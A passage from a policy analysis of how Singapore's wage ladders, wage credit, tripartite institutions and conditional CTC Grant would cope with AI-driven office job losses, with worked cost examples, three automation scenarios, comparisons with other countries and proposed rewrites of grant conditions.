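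People who lose their jobs are also taking longer to find new ones. The share of retrenched residents back in work within six months fell from 60.7 per cent in the first quarter to 54.9 per cent in the second, according to Xinhua's *Singapore labor market remains resilient in Q2, but conditions weaken* (2026). The share back in work within a year was stable.

The study of AI and professionals in the Ministry of Manpower's *Labour Market Report Fourth Quarter 2025* found no broad-based displacement. Employers retrenched 10.1 of every 1,000 resident professionals in 2025, compared with 8.0 in a normal year before the pandemic. But the number of residents in professional jobs rose by 3.5 per cent between 2023 and 2025, to 1,525,600, and there were still slightly more professional vacancies than unemployed people to fill them. Vacancies fell in early 2026, but mainly for non-professional jobs,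 according to The Straits Times' *More retrenchments in Singapore in Q1 2026 as job vacancies drop* (2026). If AI were the main cause, professional vacancies should have fallen most.

When the Ministry of Manpower surveyed firms about AI in 2026, 28.5 per cent had adopted it. Only 6.2 per cent reported cutting staff or hiring less because of AI, while 18.9 per cent reported changes such as redesigned jobs. The ministry finds this reassuring, but how reassuring it is depends on which firms the percentages cover. If 6.2 per cent of all firms made cuts, that is more than one in five of those using AI. If the figure covers only firms that use AI, fewer than one in 50 of all firms surveyed made cuts.

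The evidence on new graduates is less clear. In March 2026 unemployment among residents under 30 stood at 6.2 per cent, about twice the rate for all residents and up from 5.8 per cent three months earlier. The ministry attributed the increase to people under 25 moving between short vacation jobs. It also counted 32,800 openings for entry-level professionals, in roles such as nursing, social work, preschool teaching, auditing and IT support. Several of these require a specific qualification, so they offer little to someone with a general business degree. No Singapore study appears to track young workers by their exposure to AI, as the American payroll study does, so the graduates' difficulties could have causes other than AI.

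### Why small effects may not stay small

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite two measures of how fast AI has improved. The best score on a software engineering test rose from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to 71.7 per cent in 2024. In a 2025 study, AI matched or beat experienced professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. Models have improved considerably since then. Meng and Chen disclose that AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI drafted text, wrote the code for the analysis and charts, and searched the literature for their own paper. A research assistant might once have done much of that work.

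Firms take time to reorganise around a new tool, and most firms in Singapore have not yet adopted AI. The employment figures for 2026 therefore partly reflect what firms did with older, weaker systems. They are good evidence that mass displacement has not begun, but they are of limited use for predicting how current systems will affect employment once more firms use them.

### Cheap software gives the state little to bargain with

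A conditional grant works only if it is worth more to the firm than its obligations cost. Suppose a $20,000 AI subscription could do the work of five office staff who together cost $180,000 a year. A 70 per cent grant would give the firm $14,000, enough to pay the five for four weeks. If the firm refused the grant and dismissed them, it would save $160,000 in the first year.

The firm will keep the five workers only if it has other work for them. If that work is worth more than $180,000 a year, the firm will keep them without a grant. If it is worth less than $166,000, the firm is better off refusing the grant and letting them go. A grant that required keeping all five would therefore change the firm's decision only if that work were worth between $166,000 and $180,000. If the paperwork cost $10,000, the range would shrink to between $176,000 and $180,000.

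By contrast, a 70 per cent grant for a $200,000 machine that replaces one worker on $36,000 a year is worth $140,000, almost four years of that worker's pay. A firm might readily agree to retrain and keep the worker in return. The state's bargaining power depends on how much the technology costs compared with the wages it saves. Most of the machines in the earlier studies were expensive and saved little labour, whereas much AI software is cheap and could save a lot.

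It becomes hard to persuade firms to accept even a modest pay condition. If the firm in this example has ten other employees earning $36,000 each, a 5 per cent rise for them costs $18,000 a year, more than the whole grant.

An AI project can cost far more than a subscription. The Economic Strategy Review argues that firms gain most when they build AI into their whole operation, which means changing systems and working methods and guarding against new security risks. A firm that needs $200,000 of such work may accept conditions to get the grant. The state therefore keeps some influence over large, complicated projects, but almost none over a manager who buys ready-made software and stops hiring.

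### Jobs can disappear without a dismissal

The CTC Grant requires a benefit for every affected local worker, but a firm can shrink substantially without affecting anyone on its payroll. About 0.9 per cent of professionals in Singapore resigned each month in late 2025, according to the Ministry of Manpower. At that rate, a firm with 100 professionals that stopped replacing those who left would have about 90 after a year and 72 after three, without retrenching anybody. It could meet its commitments in full by giving all 72 a pay rise and a training course.

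Roughly ten times as many professionals resign each year as are retrenched. Most of those who resign move to other jobs, and their old employers usually replace them. The danger is that employers will stop replacing them, which would not appear in the retrenchment figures. The ministry noted that firms were already relying mainly on natural attrition and shorter hours to adjust their staffing. But attrition slows when jobs are scarce, because fewer people dare to resign.

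This matters most for young people. Residents under 30 had the lowest retrenchment rate of any age group in early 2026, at 0.8 per 1,000, yet their unemployment rate was well above average. Retrenchment rates don't count people who were never hired. The American evidence also suggests that a pay condition would target the wrong outcome, since employers there changed their hiring but hardly changed base pay.

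When firms hire fewer juniors, they also lose a way to develop experienced staff. Prime Minister Wong warned in October that AI would replace routine work and that employers should take care not to "automate away the learning that comes from it", according to CNA's *Singapore government worried AI may break 'bottom rung' of career ladder* (2026). A junior auditor who checks hundreds of invoices learns what a suspicious one looks like. If a firm gives the invoices to AI, it saves a salary now, but the shortage of experienced auditors comes years later and falls partly on other firms. Each firm therefore has too little reason to keep training juniors, and grants tied to the pay of existing staff do not change that.

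Dismissed workers depend on other protections. About nine in ten retrenched residents received retrenchment benefits in 2025, and close to eight in ten of those got at least the recommended two weeks' pay for each year of service. Of those who found work again within three to six months, about six in ten earned at least as much as before. These results are fairly good, but they come from a year in which few people lost their jobs and vacancies were plentiful.

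### Ten thousand workers among 1.5 million professionals

NTUC expected the CTC Grant to benefit nearly 10,000 workers by September 2025, three years after it opened. Even if all of them were professionals, they would make up fewer than 7 in every 1,000 residents in professional jobs. Employers retrenched almost 17,000 people in the year to September 2026. If about three quarters of them were residents, as in 2025, more residents were retrenched that year than the grant was expected to help in its first three years.

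The grant grew quickly and could reach more people than it has so far. But if AI substantially changed a tenth of residents' professional jobs in a single year, about 150,000 people would need a new job design, a pay agreement or retraining, roughly 15 times as many as the grant has reached. The $300 million the government has committed to the grant comes to less than $200 for each resident in a professional job.

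Money may be easier to find than people to negotiate and check the agreements. A committee has to understand what a group of employees does, agree on a plan and put the outcomes in writing, and e2i then has to check that the firm delivered them. This is practical for SBS Transit's technicians but would be much harder if thousands of offices reorganised in the same year. A standard form would speed up the process, but standard forms tend to produce weak promises, such as a short course for everybody.

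The wage credit has reached more than 710,000 workers, so it does operate on the scale required. The tax authority can pay it automatically because it mainly has to check whether a lower-wage worker's pay rose by enough. But many workers would need training or redesigned jobs if AI changed their work, and the credit does not require employers to provide either.

### Plans for three years, software that changes in months

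The cleaning ladder sets wages up to June 2029. That suits an industry where companies bid for long contracts and a cleaner's job changes slowly. Leading AI companies release new or improved models every few months. If a release comes every four months, there will be nine during a three-year wage schedule and three in the year a firm has to complete a CTC project.

The worker side of a committee endorses a plan once, before the firm applies for the grant. This is usually enough for a machine, because a tyre scanner bought in 2026 will still do the same job in 2028. But AI software changes after the firm has bought it. Suppose a union endorses a system that drafts invoices for clerks to check, and two years later the same subscription includes a version that checks its own drafts and chases late payments. The firm can now do without the clerks and doesn't need another grant to do so, and nothing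 in the grant's published rules appears to require it to return to the committee.

Firms can also change how they use a product they already have. The American study found job losses where AI mainly did the task and none where it mainly helped workers do it, but the same software may do both. A committee could approve software to help workers and later find that the firm is using it to replace them.

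Official evaluations take even longer. The latest study of the Enterprise Development Grant came out in 2026 and used data up to 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. If officials wait for evidence of that quality before changing the conditions on AI grants, they will be setting rules for technology that is several years old.

The gap between releases overstates the problem in one way, because a new model displaces no workers until a firm reorganises its work. But a firm that adopts late still gets the latest version. A small accounting firm that waits until 2028 will skip the weak systems of 2023 and start with whatever is available that year.

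### Ladders for cleaners, losses among professionals

Singapore built its wage ladders for jobs such as cleaning and security. Retrenchments there now fall mainly on professionals, who were almost nine times as likely to be retrenched in early 2026 as production workers, drivers, cleaners and labourers. AI has also spread furthest in office-based industries. The Ministry of Manpower found that 74.1 per cent of firms in information and communications had adopted it, as had 57.5 per cent in professional services and 56.4 per cent in finance and insurance.

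A minimum wage does little for professionals because it doesn't protect them from their main risk, which is losing their job or never getting one. The entry-level openings that the ministry counted also pay between $2,300 and $5,000 a month, well above the LQS of $1,800. Many pay more than $3,000, the ceiling for the wage credit.

It would also be hard to write a ladder for most office professions. Guards do similar work at different companies, so employers and unions can agree on what separates an officer from a supervisor and which courses lead from one to the other. Marketing executives' work differs from firm to firm. AI is also changing that work, so some of the tasks used to define job levels could be gone before a tripartite cluster had agreed on the levels.

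One of the nine ladders does cover office work, by administrators, and it may be the riskiest. Software can already do much of an administrator's job, so each scheduled pay rise gives employers a further reason to use it, whereas raising a cleaner's minimum pay does not make a stair-climbing robot available.

The conditional grant is more adaptable because it isn't tied to particular occupations. An insurer or a law firm could form a committee and apply, just as a bus company can.

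### What can the model's defenders reply?

Small firms still need help adopting AI. The Economic Strategy Review found that many lack the money, skills and data to use it well, and that they struggle to navigate existing support schemes. Cheap software is of little use to a workshop with eight employees and no IT staff unless somebody sets it up. A grant that pays for this help can still change what the workshop does, and the workshop may accept conditions in return. But displacement is likely to start in firms that can adopt AI without help, which are also the best able to replace staff with it and have the least need for a grant.

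Jobs that require physical work or personal care will probably change later than office jobs. In the third quarter of 2026, most of the growth in residents' employment came from essential and public services. The review expects preschool education, allied health and social services to hold up better against AI, and wants to raise their pay and quality. This is a stronger reply. If displaced office workers move into these sectors, good wage floors there will matter to more people, and Singapore already has experience setting them. But these jobs are not permanently safe, and a 50-year-old bank manager may be unwilling or unable to become a nursing assistant.

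The committees could also give workers early warning that a firm intends to automate, even if no public money is involved. Far more firms have a committee than a grant, and NTUC plans to expand the programme, as Ng reported. The trust needed for such warnings takes years to build, so Singapore has an advantage over countries that would have to start during a crisis. But a committee has limited influence without a grant, because a manager can decline its requests to delay automation or retrain workers.

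### What happens when output no longer depends on workers?

All five problems would be easier to manage if AI simply made workers more productive. Singapore's model assumes that productivity and pay can rise together, which works only while the firm still needs its workers to produce the extra output.

Imagine an accounting firm that has $2 million a year left after paying for everything except wages. It employs 20 people at $60,000 each, a total of $1.2 million, so the labour share is 60 per cent. AI then allows two people to serve the same clients, and income per employee rises tenfold, from $100,000 to $1 million. Even if the firm raises both salaries by 50 per cent, to $90,000, the labour share falls to 9 per cent. To bring it back to 60 per cent, the firm would have to pay each of them $600,000.

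No employer would agree to that, because the 18 workers who lost their jobs could do the same work for much less. What an employer will pay depends on what it would lose if a worker left, not on its average income per worker. Finland's factories needed people to run their new machines and hired more as they grew. In the accounting firm, average income per worker rises because so few workers are left. A rule linking pay to productivity would make the two remaining workers rich without helping the other 18.

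The firm may not keep the gain either. If its competitors bought the same software and cut their fees, it would have to cut its own, and most of the benefit would go to clients. Workers would gain slightly as consumers, but the firm would have little surplus to share with them under the grant's conditions.

By the same arithmetic, a country whose labour share fell from 60 to 30 per cent would have to double its national income to keep total pay the same. In that situation, Korinek and Stiglitz favour redistributing income over steering technology.

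### Three scenarios

How much of the model would still work depends on how much office work AI takes over and how fast. The scenarios below assume that Singapore's residents hold one million office jobs. This round number is invented, and it is lower than the official count of professionals because that count also includes nurses, teachers and technicians. The job losses are also assumptions, not forecasts.

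| | Gradual | Fast | Near-complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office jobs lost | 10,000 a year | 100,000 a year | 900,000 within five years |
| Wage ladders | Work much as now | Protect pay in manual and care jobs, but may limit hiring | Still useful where people do the work |
| Wage credit | Works much as now | Pays out less as employers give fewer rises | Little use to people without jobs |
| Conditional grants | Useful for small firms and complex projects | Too small and too easy to refuse | Pay for automation that would happen anyway |
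| Training conditions | Useful if courses lead to other work | Limited by the number of vacancies | Useful only for the jobs that remain |

**Gradual change.** Singapore could easily absorb the loss of 10,000 office jobs a year. The number of residents in professional jobs grew by 16,000 in 2025. Most firms could avoid dismissals by relying on resignations and retirements, and displaced workers would have other vacancies to apply for. Committees would have time to redesign jobs, and retrained clerks could expect to use their new skills. Deadweight and weak checking would remain problems. The gap in coverage for new graduates would also remain, and they could suffer even in this mild scenario if employers made most of the cuts at entry level. The figures for 2026 are broadly consistent with this scenario or a milder one.

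If fast automation eliminated 100,000 jobs a year, Singapore would lose 25,000 in an average quarter, about twice as many as employers retrenched in the worst quarter of the global financial crisis. Singapore had 73,300 vacancies of all kinds in March 2026. The Career Conversion Programmes helped just over 6,000 people into new roles in 2025. American evidence suggests that the benefits of retraining depend on employers being short of staff.

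Conditional grants would matter least to the firms making the largest cuts, since those firms would save far more in wages than any grant could offer. Wage ladders would matter more. As office workers looked for other work, employers in cleaning, shops and restaurants would have many more applicants and could fill jobs at lower pay. A legal floor would prevent that, but it would also prevent employers from adding jobs that pay less, so some applicants would find no work. The wage credit would shrink even if no one decided to cut it, because employers with plenty of applicants have little reason to raise pay beyond what the ladder requires.

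Tripartism could still help the government, employers and unions agree on notice periods, who leaves first and how to share the remaining work. But they would be negotiating over losses, and grants tied to pay rises give them few tools for that.

**Near-complete automation of office work.** Here AI does almost everything an office employee does, at a fraction of the cost, and 900,000 people lose their jobs within five years. Firms would automate as quickly as they could even without a subsidy, so every dollar of grant would be deadweight. A promise to raise the pay of remaining staff would cover a small minority, some of whom would have jobs only because the law required a human or customers insisted on one.

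Wage floors would still protect people who clean, build, cook and care for others, as long as machines cannot do that work more cheaply. With so many people competing for these jobs, the floors might be the only thing keeping pay from collapsing, but they could not create enough work for everyone.

Unions would be weaker in the workplace, because a threat to withhold labour puts little pressure on an employer that no longer needs it. NTUC might keep its influence longer than unions elsewhere, because that influence is partly political: its leader is also a minister in the prime minister's office. But it would be bargaining over how the country distributes its income, and wages would be only a small part of that.

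## Could it work without Singapore's unions, labour rules and public finances?

Malaysia took the idea of progressive wages from Singapore but did not make them legally compulsory. A government that wanted to copy more of the model would need substitutes for institutions that Singapore built mostly for other purposes.

NTUC negotiates the wage ladders, its representatives endorse firms' plans, and its institute e2i pays out the CTC Grant. Nearly all of Singapore's union members belong to NTUC affiliates, so the government and employers need to negotiate with only one organisation. The state can deny licences to cleaning and security companies that underpay. Quotas and levies on foreign workers discourage employers from hiring cheaper foreign staff when local wages rise. Past budget surpluses, and the income from investing them, help pay for grants and refunds. Singapore also has a single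 level of government. The agencies that license cleaning companies, issue work passes and refund wages all answer to one cabinet, and no neighbouring province can offer a firm the same grant without conditions.

Budget surpluses are the easiest of these to do without. Employers and their customers pay for the wage ladders, and the government has committed only $300 million to the CTC Grant. The wage credit is far more expensive. At about $5,000 per worker over three years, it would cost $100 billion in a country with 20 million low-paid workers. A government with large debts could phase in its ladder more slowly instead, or attach conditions to a subsidy it already pays, as the US Congress did with clean-energy credits.

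### Quotas and levies on foreign workers

Singapore limits how many foreigners below professional level a firm can employ relative to its local staff, and charges a monthly levy for each of them. Suppose these foreigners can make up at most 35 per cent of the workforce, and a firm has 65 local and 35 foreign employees. If it dismisses 13 locals, it can keep only 28 foreigners, so it loses seven foreign workers as well. A local employee counts in full only if paid at least the Local Qualifying Salary (LQS), so the firm can't raise its quota by giving locals token jobs at very low pay.

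The government may soon use this power to protect dismissed workers too. Acting manpower minister Jasmin Lau said her ministry was considering restricting employers' access to foreign workers or grants if they can afford retrenchment benefits but don't pay them (Ng, 2026, *MOM plans to increase worker support ahead of job market shifts*).

The quotas do not protect workers from being replaced by software. They may encourage automation, since an employer that can't hire more people has a stronger reason to buy machines. When the United States stopped admitting Mexican seasonal farm workers after 1964, California's tomato growers soon switched to mechanical harvesters. The quotas also do little for professionals, who now make up nine in ten retrenched workers by Lau's figures. Foreign professionals on Employment Passes must earn a minimum salary and usually pass a points test, but they are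 exempt from the quota and levy.

Few other governments have this kind of power over employers. A German cleaning company can hire workers from anywhere in the European Union without a permit, and most American shops and restaurants never sponsor a visa, so a threat to withhold work passes would put little pressure on them.

### Is NTUC a partner or a subordinate?

The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed Singapore since 1959. When it split in 1961, its nationalist leaders set up the organisation that became NTUC as a rival to the left wing's Singapore Association of Trade Unions, according to Leggett (2007). The government then helped NTUC win. It refused to register the rival federation in 1963 and detained prominent union leaders for long periods without trial, according to Asia Times's *Recalling Singapore's forgotten unions* (2017). That October the federation called a two-day strike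 of 100,000 workers because the government was moving to deregister seven of the federation's biggest unions, according to the National Library Board (2015). When NTUC was registered in 1964, its affiliates had 73 per cent of the country's union members.

The PAP and NTUC formalised their ties in 1980, when NTUC's secretary-general became a minister, according to HSEU, the NTUC union for healthcare staff. Today the vast majority of PAP members of parliament serve as advisers to NTUC unions, according to *Built on Common Ground* in the party's magazine.

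The government presents this closeness as a strength. The Civil Service College's *The Future of Tripartism in Singapore* argues that NTUC supports economic growth voluntarily, because growth preserves workers' jobs and incomes, and that this helps disprove the charge that unions are "de facto arms of the government". Lim Swee Say told Ho that the wage ladders would have been impossible without trust between the parties in each sector. The history of the cleaning ladder supports him, since NTUC proposed the model and the ladder became compulsory only about two years after the tripartite cluster recommended it in 2012.

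Critics doubt that NTUC could oppose the government. Law professor Eugene Tan argued that NTUC needs more distance from its partners to speak independently for workers, according to SMU's *Pros and cons symbiotic relationship between PAP and NTUC* (2024). NTUC has preferred arbitration to strikes since its early years, and during the 1985 recession it agreed to hold down wages to reduce business costs. That restraint may have saved jobs, as NTUC's defenders would say, but a union that could not refuse would have acted the same way.

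Wong said in 2025 that NTUC's leader had traditionally held a Cabinet position, but Ng Chee Meng held no ministerial post between July 2020 and July 2026, according to his Parliament of Singapore profile. The government still expanded the ladders and launched the CTC Grant during that time, so a country copying the model may not need a union leader in cabinet. But the party ties remained, so this period does not show how the model would work with an independent federation.

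Union independence probably mattered less for the wage ladders, because the government also wanted low pay to rise. It could matter more with AI. The Economic Strategy Review opposed slowing AI down to protect existing jobs, but workers whose jobs are at risk may want their union to slow it down. NTUC has committed itself to spreading AI, and its partners include Amazon Web Services, Huawei and the consultancies KPMG and PwC, as Ng reported in October. All four sell AI products or advice on using them.

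NTUC still presses for things that employers dislike. In May 2026 it called for firms to notify the government of retrenchments earlier, before workers' last day. In his *Response Speech at Motion*, Tan See Leng, then manpower minister, said he wanted notice by the last day "as far as possible" but also wanted to balance businesses' concerns. The rule that emerges from the current review of employment law will give some indication of NTUC's influence.

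### What has the Tripartite Jobs Council done?

The Ministry of Manpower, NTUC and SNEF announced on 29 April 2026 that they would form a Tripartite Jobs Council, which NTUC initiated, to manage AI's effects on work. The Ministry of Manpower's *MOM, NTUC, SNEF to Form Tripartite Jobs Council* lists three tasks for the council: coordinating support for firms that reorganise work around AI, expanding training and helping workers at risk move to other jobs, and raising public awareness of AI. *Tripartite partners announce new jobs council to support workers and businesses* (Tan, 2026) reports that, at the launch, NTUC's leader spoke of young people who no longer trust qualifications to get them a job and older workers who fear their skills are out of date.

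The three organisations promised details of the council's membership and plans "in the coming months". By early December they appeared to have published neither a list of members nor any decisions. The tripartite group reviewing employment law, however, named its members when it first met (Ministry of Manpower, 2025). In June, Tan See Leng told the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, that the council had been set up in April and would ensure that all parts of the workforce shared the gains from AI (*Plenary Speech at 114th International Labour Conference*). No public document gives the council power to set wages, refuse grants or bind firms.

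Its most concrete plan concerns the Company Training Committees. Tan agreed in May to explore bringing SNEF into them through the council, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Parliament supports motion on no jobless growth amid AI disruption*. More than 3,800 committees have formed since 2019, and they have reportedly benefited over 300,000 workers. That is about 30 times the number NTUC expected the CTC Grant to help by September 2025, so most of these workers must have benefited in ways the grant did not require. NTUC also wants committees to run projects across whole sectors, as Ng (2026) reported in *NTUC’s first job security chief has two worries*.

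Much of the work happens outside the council. SNEF advises firms on a government job-redesign grant. Tan said the grant requires firms to support outcomes such as wage growth and retention. In November the health ministry and HSEU announced a separate council to redesign healthcare jobs, train staff and help those whose roles disappear. It will not meet until April 2027 (Yap, 2026, *New tripartite council formed to prepare healthcare workforce for the future*).

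Other governments can easily set up councils like these. Canada launched one in March 2026 to study labour issues and give advice (Employment and Social Development Canada's *Government of Canada creates new Tripartite Advisory Council for Labour Policy*). The European Union holds a tripartite summit twice a year, which the Council of the EU describes as a forum for dialogue. Neither the Canadian council nor the EU summit can withdraw licences or withhold grants.

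### What could replace tripartism elsewhere?

No single institution abroad does everything that NTUC and its partners do, but several could do part of it.

| Substitute | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Sector agreement | Set pay and training for every employer it covers | Assess or fund one firm's automation plan |
| Works council | Negotiate over a firm's plan and check that it keeps its promises | Set pay across a sector, or forbid job cuts |
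| Public procurement | Require pay and training from firms that sell to the state | Reach firms with only private customers |
| Tax authority | Pay wage credits and check wages | Judge whether a firm has really redesigned a job |
| US state licensing board | Suspend firms that underpay, if state law allows it | Reach most office work |

Germany's cleaning industry already has a short wage ladder, with one minimum for indoor cleaning and a higher one for cleaning windows and façades. The industry's union and employers' association agree on both minimums, and the government makes them binding on all cleaning companies. Sector agreements don't always need strong unions. Only about one in ten French employees belongs to a union, but agreements cover nearly everyone because the state extends them to firms that did not sign. However, sector agreements cannot make a firm that received a grant share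 its own gains with its workers. In Finland, sector-wide pay-setting may explain why machinery grants did not raise wages at the firms that won them.

Works councils elected by employees could do the job of Singapore's training committees. In Germany, their rights apply whether or not the firm wants public money. An employer must inform its council about plans to use AI, and must do so again when it plans further changes, whereas a Singapore committee endorses a grant plan only once. The council can also call in an expert at the employer's expense. If a firm with more than 20 employees plans large job cuts, the council can usually insist on compensation for those affected. But fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has a council, and small firms are the least likely to have one.

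Someone also has to help the people firms let go find new jobs. NTUC's e2i says it placed about 40,000 workers in jobs in 2025. In Sweden, unions and employers jointly run employer-funded "job security councils" that advise dismissed workers and help them find work.

Tax authorities can act quickly where they have good payroll records. In 2020, during the pandemic, Britain's tax authority began paying part of furloughed workers' wages a month after the government announced the scheme. A wage credit could use the same records, but officials could not tell from them whether a training course was useful.

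Licensing boards in the United States mostly cover individuals, such as barbers and electricians, though many states also license security companies and building contractors. A state could add pay rules to those company licences, but it would need to supervise the boards closely, because their members often work in the trade and gain from keeping competitors out. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that North Carolina's dental board, run mainly by practising dentists, was not immune from competition law when it drove out cheaper teeth-whitening businesses.

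California's fast-food council is closer to one of Singapore's tripartite clusters. Its members represent restaurant companies, franchise owners and workers, and it can raise the industry's minimum wage, which state law set at US$20 an hour in April 2024. However, it doesn't set higher wage steps tied to training.

### Legal limits, rival regions and weak enforcement

Courts may strike down some conditions. In 2008 the European Union's highest court ruled against the German state of Lower Saxony, which had required builders on public contracts to pay the wages in a collective agreement that did not bind the whole industry. In 2015 it accepted a minimum wage that another German state had set by law for public contracts. A wage condition is therefore safer if legislators set the wage themselves.

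An American state can usually require firms to raise pay or train staff in return for a grant. Requiring a union's signature would be riskier, because federal law governs relations between unions and employers. In 2008 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that barred employers from using state funds to promote or oppose unions. Even a training committee could be illegal in a company without a union, because federal law bans worker organisations that an employer dominates. In 1992 the federal labour board applied that ban to a manufacturer whose committees of managers and employees discussed matters such as pay and absenteeism. Only about 6 per cent of American private-sector employees belong to a union, so most potential applicants would face this problem.

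Regions that compete for investment have a reason to drop conditions. If two states each offer a company US$1 million and one requires pay rises that cost US$300,000, a company that likes both sites equally will choose the state that doesn't. But Bartik's review suggests that incentives change at most a quarter of companies' decisions about where to invest. A state that insists on conditions would lose some projects, though many of the firms that refused its terms would probably invest there anyway, without the subsidy.

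In poorer countries, many people work informally, outside payroll records and beyond the reach of inspectors. A wage ladder tied to licences does not cover unlicensed businesses, and raising costs for licensed firms gives other firms a reason to stay unregistered. Even if the state paid grants only after firms met their obligations, it would need honest officials to check the results.

An outside body can sometimes check whether firms meet their obligations. Under a 1999 trade agreement, the United States let Cambodia export more clothing if its factories improved working conditions, and the ILO inspected them. This gave exporters a strong reason to comply but did not affect firms that sold only within Cambodia. The extra quota lost its value when the worldwide system of clothing quotas ended in 2005.

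## How could the conditions be rewritten for AI, and what are the alternatives?

Singapore has most of the institutions that other countries would have to build, but the worker conditions in its main grants date from 2020 and 2022, before firms could buy software that does much of an office worker's job. The Economic Strategy Review called for AI support to come with clear expectations on job redesign and training, but did not specify what firms must achieve, a deadline or a penalty.

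By early December the government did not appear to have published any new worker condition for AI grants. In August an MP, Saktiandi Supaat, asked whether employers that receive large grants would have to give earlier notice of layoffs and do more to help workers find other jobs. The Ministry of Manpower replied in its *Written Answer to PQ on Earlier employment facilitation for retrenched workers* (2026) that the existing duty to notify applies to all employers with ten or more workers, with or without a grant. It did not commit to asking more of grant recipients.

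Officials also seem to be measuring the wrong things. In *Written reply to PQ on Measuring productivity improvements*, Tan (2026) told parliament that the government checks whether firms that receive AI support improve their processes or their labour productivity, but that it has too little data to judge the effect. A firm that dismissed half its staff and kept its output the same would double its labour productivity and so pass this test. The government also cannot yet say how much it spends on AI adoption. According to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on AI Capability Building Support* (2026), the AI-specific schemes are too new for meaningful figures, and data on the broader grants do not separate out the AI part of a project.

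The support keeps growing. In October, Singapore's government set aside more than S$45 million to help manufacturers adopt AI, according to CNA's *More than S$45 million set aside to help Singapore manufacturers adopt AI* (2026). The closest thing to a new condition is the manpower ministry's idea of restricting grants for firms that can afford retrenchment benefits but don't pay them.

### Paying later, or taking money back

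The CTC Grant pays only after a firm has kept its promises, but the firm could cut staff a few months later. An AI grant could spread the payments out, for example by paying $40,000 when the system starts running and $40,000 after each of the next two years if the promised results still hold. The firm would then risk losing the remaining payments if it broke its promises during those two years, when the software may change several times. However, the firm would have to wait for its money, which is hardest for small companies.

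Paying for results works only if officials can observe them. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Productivity Gains from AI* (2025) says it is challenging to isolate wage growth due to AI alone, so a contract that paid for "gains from AI" would lead to disputes. Officials can check headcount and total pay from records of compulsory savings contributions, but they would still pay for some jobs and raises that the firm had planned anyway.

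A clawback would let the state pay early, but the firm would risk only the grant. A firm that received $120,000 and then replaced five clerks who each earned $4,000 a month would save $240,000 a year in wages. It could repay the grant with interest and still come out ahead within a year. Japan's formula, which reduces the repayment for a firm that partly keeps its promise, would deter it even less. The state could add a fine, but that would discourage some firms from applying, and a bankrupt firm could not pay it.

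### Conditions on payroll and first jobs

A condition on total payroll would remove much of the incentive to cut staff. For an AI grant, the payroll target should rise with wages in the sector and fall if the firm loses sales. It should also exclude pay above a ceiling, so that executives' bonuses don't count. Even then, many firms would refuse the grant, because the condition rules out the payroll savings they buy AI to make.

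A payroll condition protects existing staff but doesn't help young people get hired. Acting manpower minister Jasmin Lau said in November that AI was not yet displacing workers, but that some firms were hiring more slowly while they tried it out, as Ng reported. The state could, for example, ask a firm that usually hires six beginners a year to hire at least five a year for the next three years.

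A firm required to hire beginners might make room for them by letting older employees go, or give them jobs in which they learn nothing. It might also call them trainees and replace them every few months. Lau's ministry plans longer and more structured traineeships for graduates, which could help, but a hiring condition should count only people the firm still employs a year later. It should also define beginners by experience, so that a 45-year-old who changes occupation counts.

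Hiring quotas suit large firms better than small ones, which may take on only one beginner every few years. Larger firms are also more likely to use AI, but they can most easily do without the grant. In 2026, 27.2 per cent of firms with fewer than 200 employees had adopted AI, against 54.8 per cent of those with 200 to 500, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Breakdown of AI adopting firms* (2026).

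### Duties to people who lose their jobs

A grant could require the firm to pay retrenchment benefits and, say, $5,000 for training that the dismissed worker chooses, so a data entry clerk could train for a hospital job. For a clerk on $4,000 a month with eight years' service, the recommended benefit of two weeks' pay per year of service comes to about $14,800. With the training money, the firm would pay just under $20,000 to save $48,000 a year, so the requirement would compensate the clerk but would rarely save the job.

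Firms could avoid the duty by calling the dismissal something else. CNA's *NTUC concerned about employers presenting retrenchments as 'new opportunities'* (2026) describes employers that ask staff to reapply for jobs abroad, which manpower experts say is meant to avoid the appearance of a retrenchment. The ministry and its partners are working on clearer guidance about what counts as a retrenchment, according to Germaine Wong's *Manpower Ministry reviews retrenchment measures amid signs of softening labour market* (2026). A grant could instead apply the duty to anyone who leaves and is not replaced within six months. That would cover disguised dismissals and cuts through attrition, but the firm would also have to pay people who left for better jobs.

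### Publishing results and staggering the grants

The agencies could publish what each firm received and promised, along with its headcount, pay and number of beginners hired. Staff could then check the official record against their own experience. In September Lau urged companies to be more open about their AI plans and not to mistake "a quiet workforce for an agreeable workforce", according to CNA's *Companies should be more transparent with workers about AI plans* (2026). Publishing the records would turn that request into a duty for grant recipients. Some firms would refuse to show rivals their figures, and in a firm of five people average pay can reveal what individuals earn, so small firms would need to report in broad bands.

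Publishing numbers is safer than publishing firms' explanations. Since 2025, New York State has asked employers that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI or automation played a part. According to press reports in the following months, no employer had ticked it.

A staggered start could show what would have happened without the grant, which published figures still do not show. Suppose 400 firms qualify and the year's budget covers 200. A lottery decides which firms start now and which wait a year. Economists then follow everyone who worked at the 400 firms on the day of the draw, including those who later leave, and compare pay and employment between the two groups. If most of the waiting firms buy the software anyway, the grant is largely paying for purchases that firms would have made without it, and the government finds this out within a year instead of four.

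Officials could also assign firms by lottery to ordinary or stricter conditions. Comparing the two groups would show what the conditions add, which nobody seems to have measured in Singapore or Japan. The comparison must include firms that turn the grant down because of the stricter terms, or the terms will look better than they are. Firms that have to wait for the grant lose a year of support, which hurts them if the grant works. They must not get a similar grant elsewhere while they wait, since that would hide part of the effect.

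### A sample condition and how to get round it

A grant agreement that combined several of these ideas might read:

> For two years after the AI system starts running, the firm keeps its monthly payroll for local staff at or above the average for the year before it applied, adjusted for wage growth in its sector and counting no more than $8,000 for any one person. Each year it hires at least three local people with less than two years' experience in the field and employs them for at least twelve months. It pays anyone whose job it removes the recommended retrenchment benefit and $5,000 for training. It consults its Company Training Committee before the system takes on new tasks. The state pays a third of the grant at the start and a third after each of the two years.

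A firm with 20 local employees and a monthly payroll of $100,000 could receive $120,000 on these terms, dismiss five clerks who each earn $4,000 a month, and hire three beginners at $4,000 and a manager at $8,000. Its payroll would still be $100,000, and it would have met the condition in full as long as it paid the clerks what it owed them. The grant would have worked if the government wanted to preserve total pay and first jobs, but failed if it wanted to keep clerks employed.

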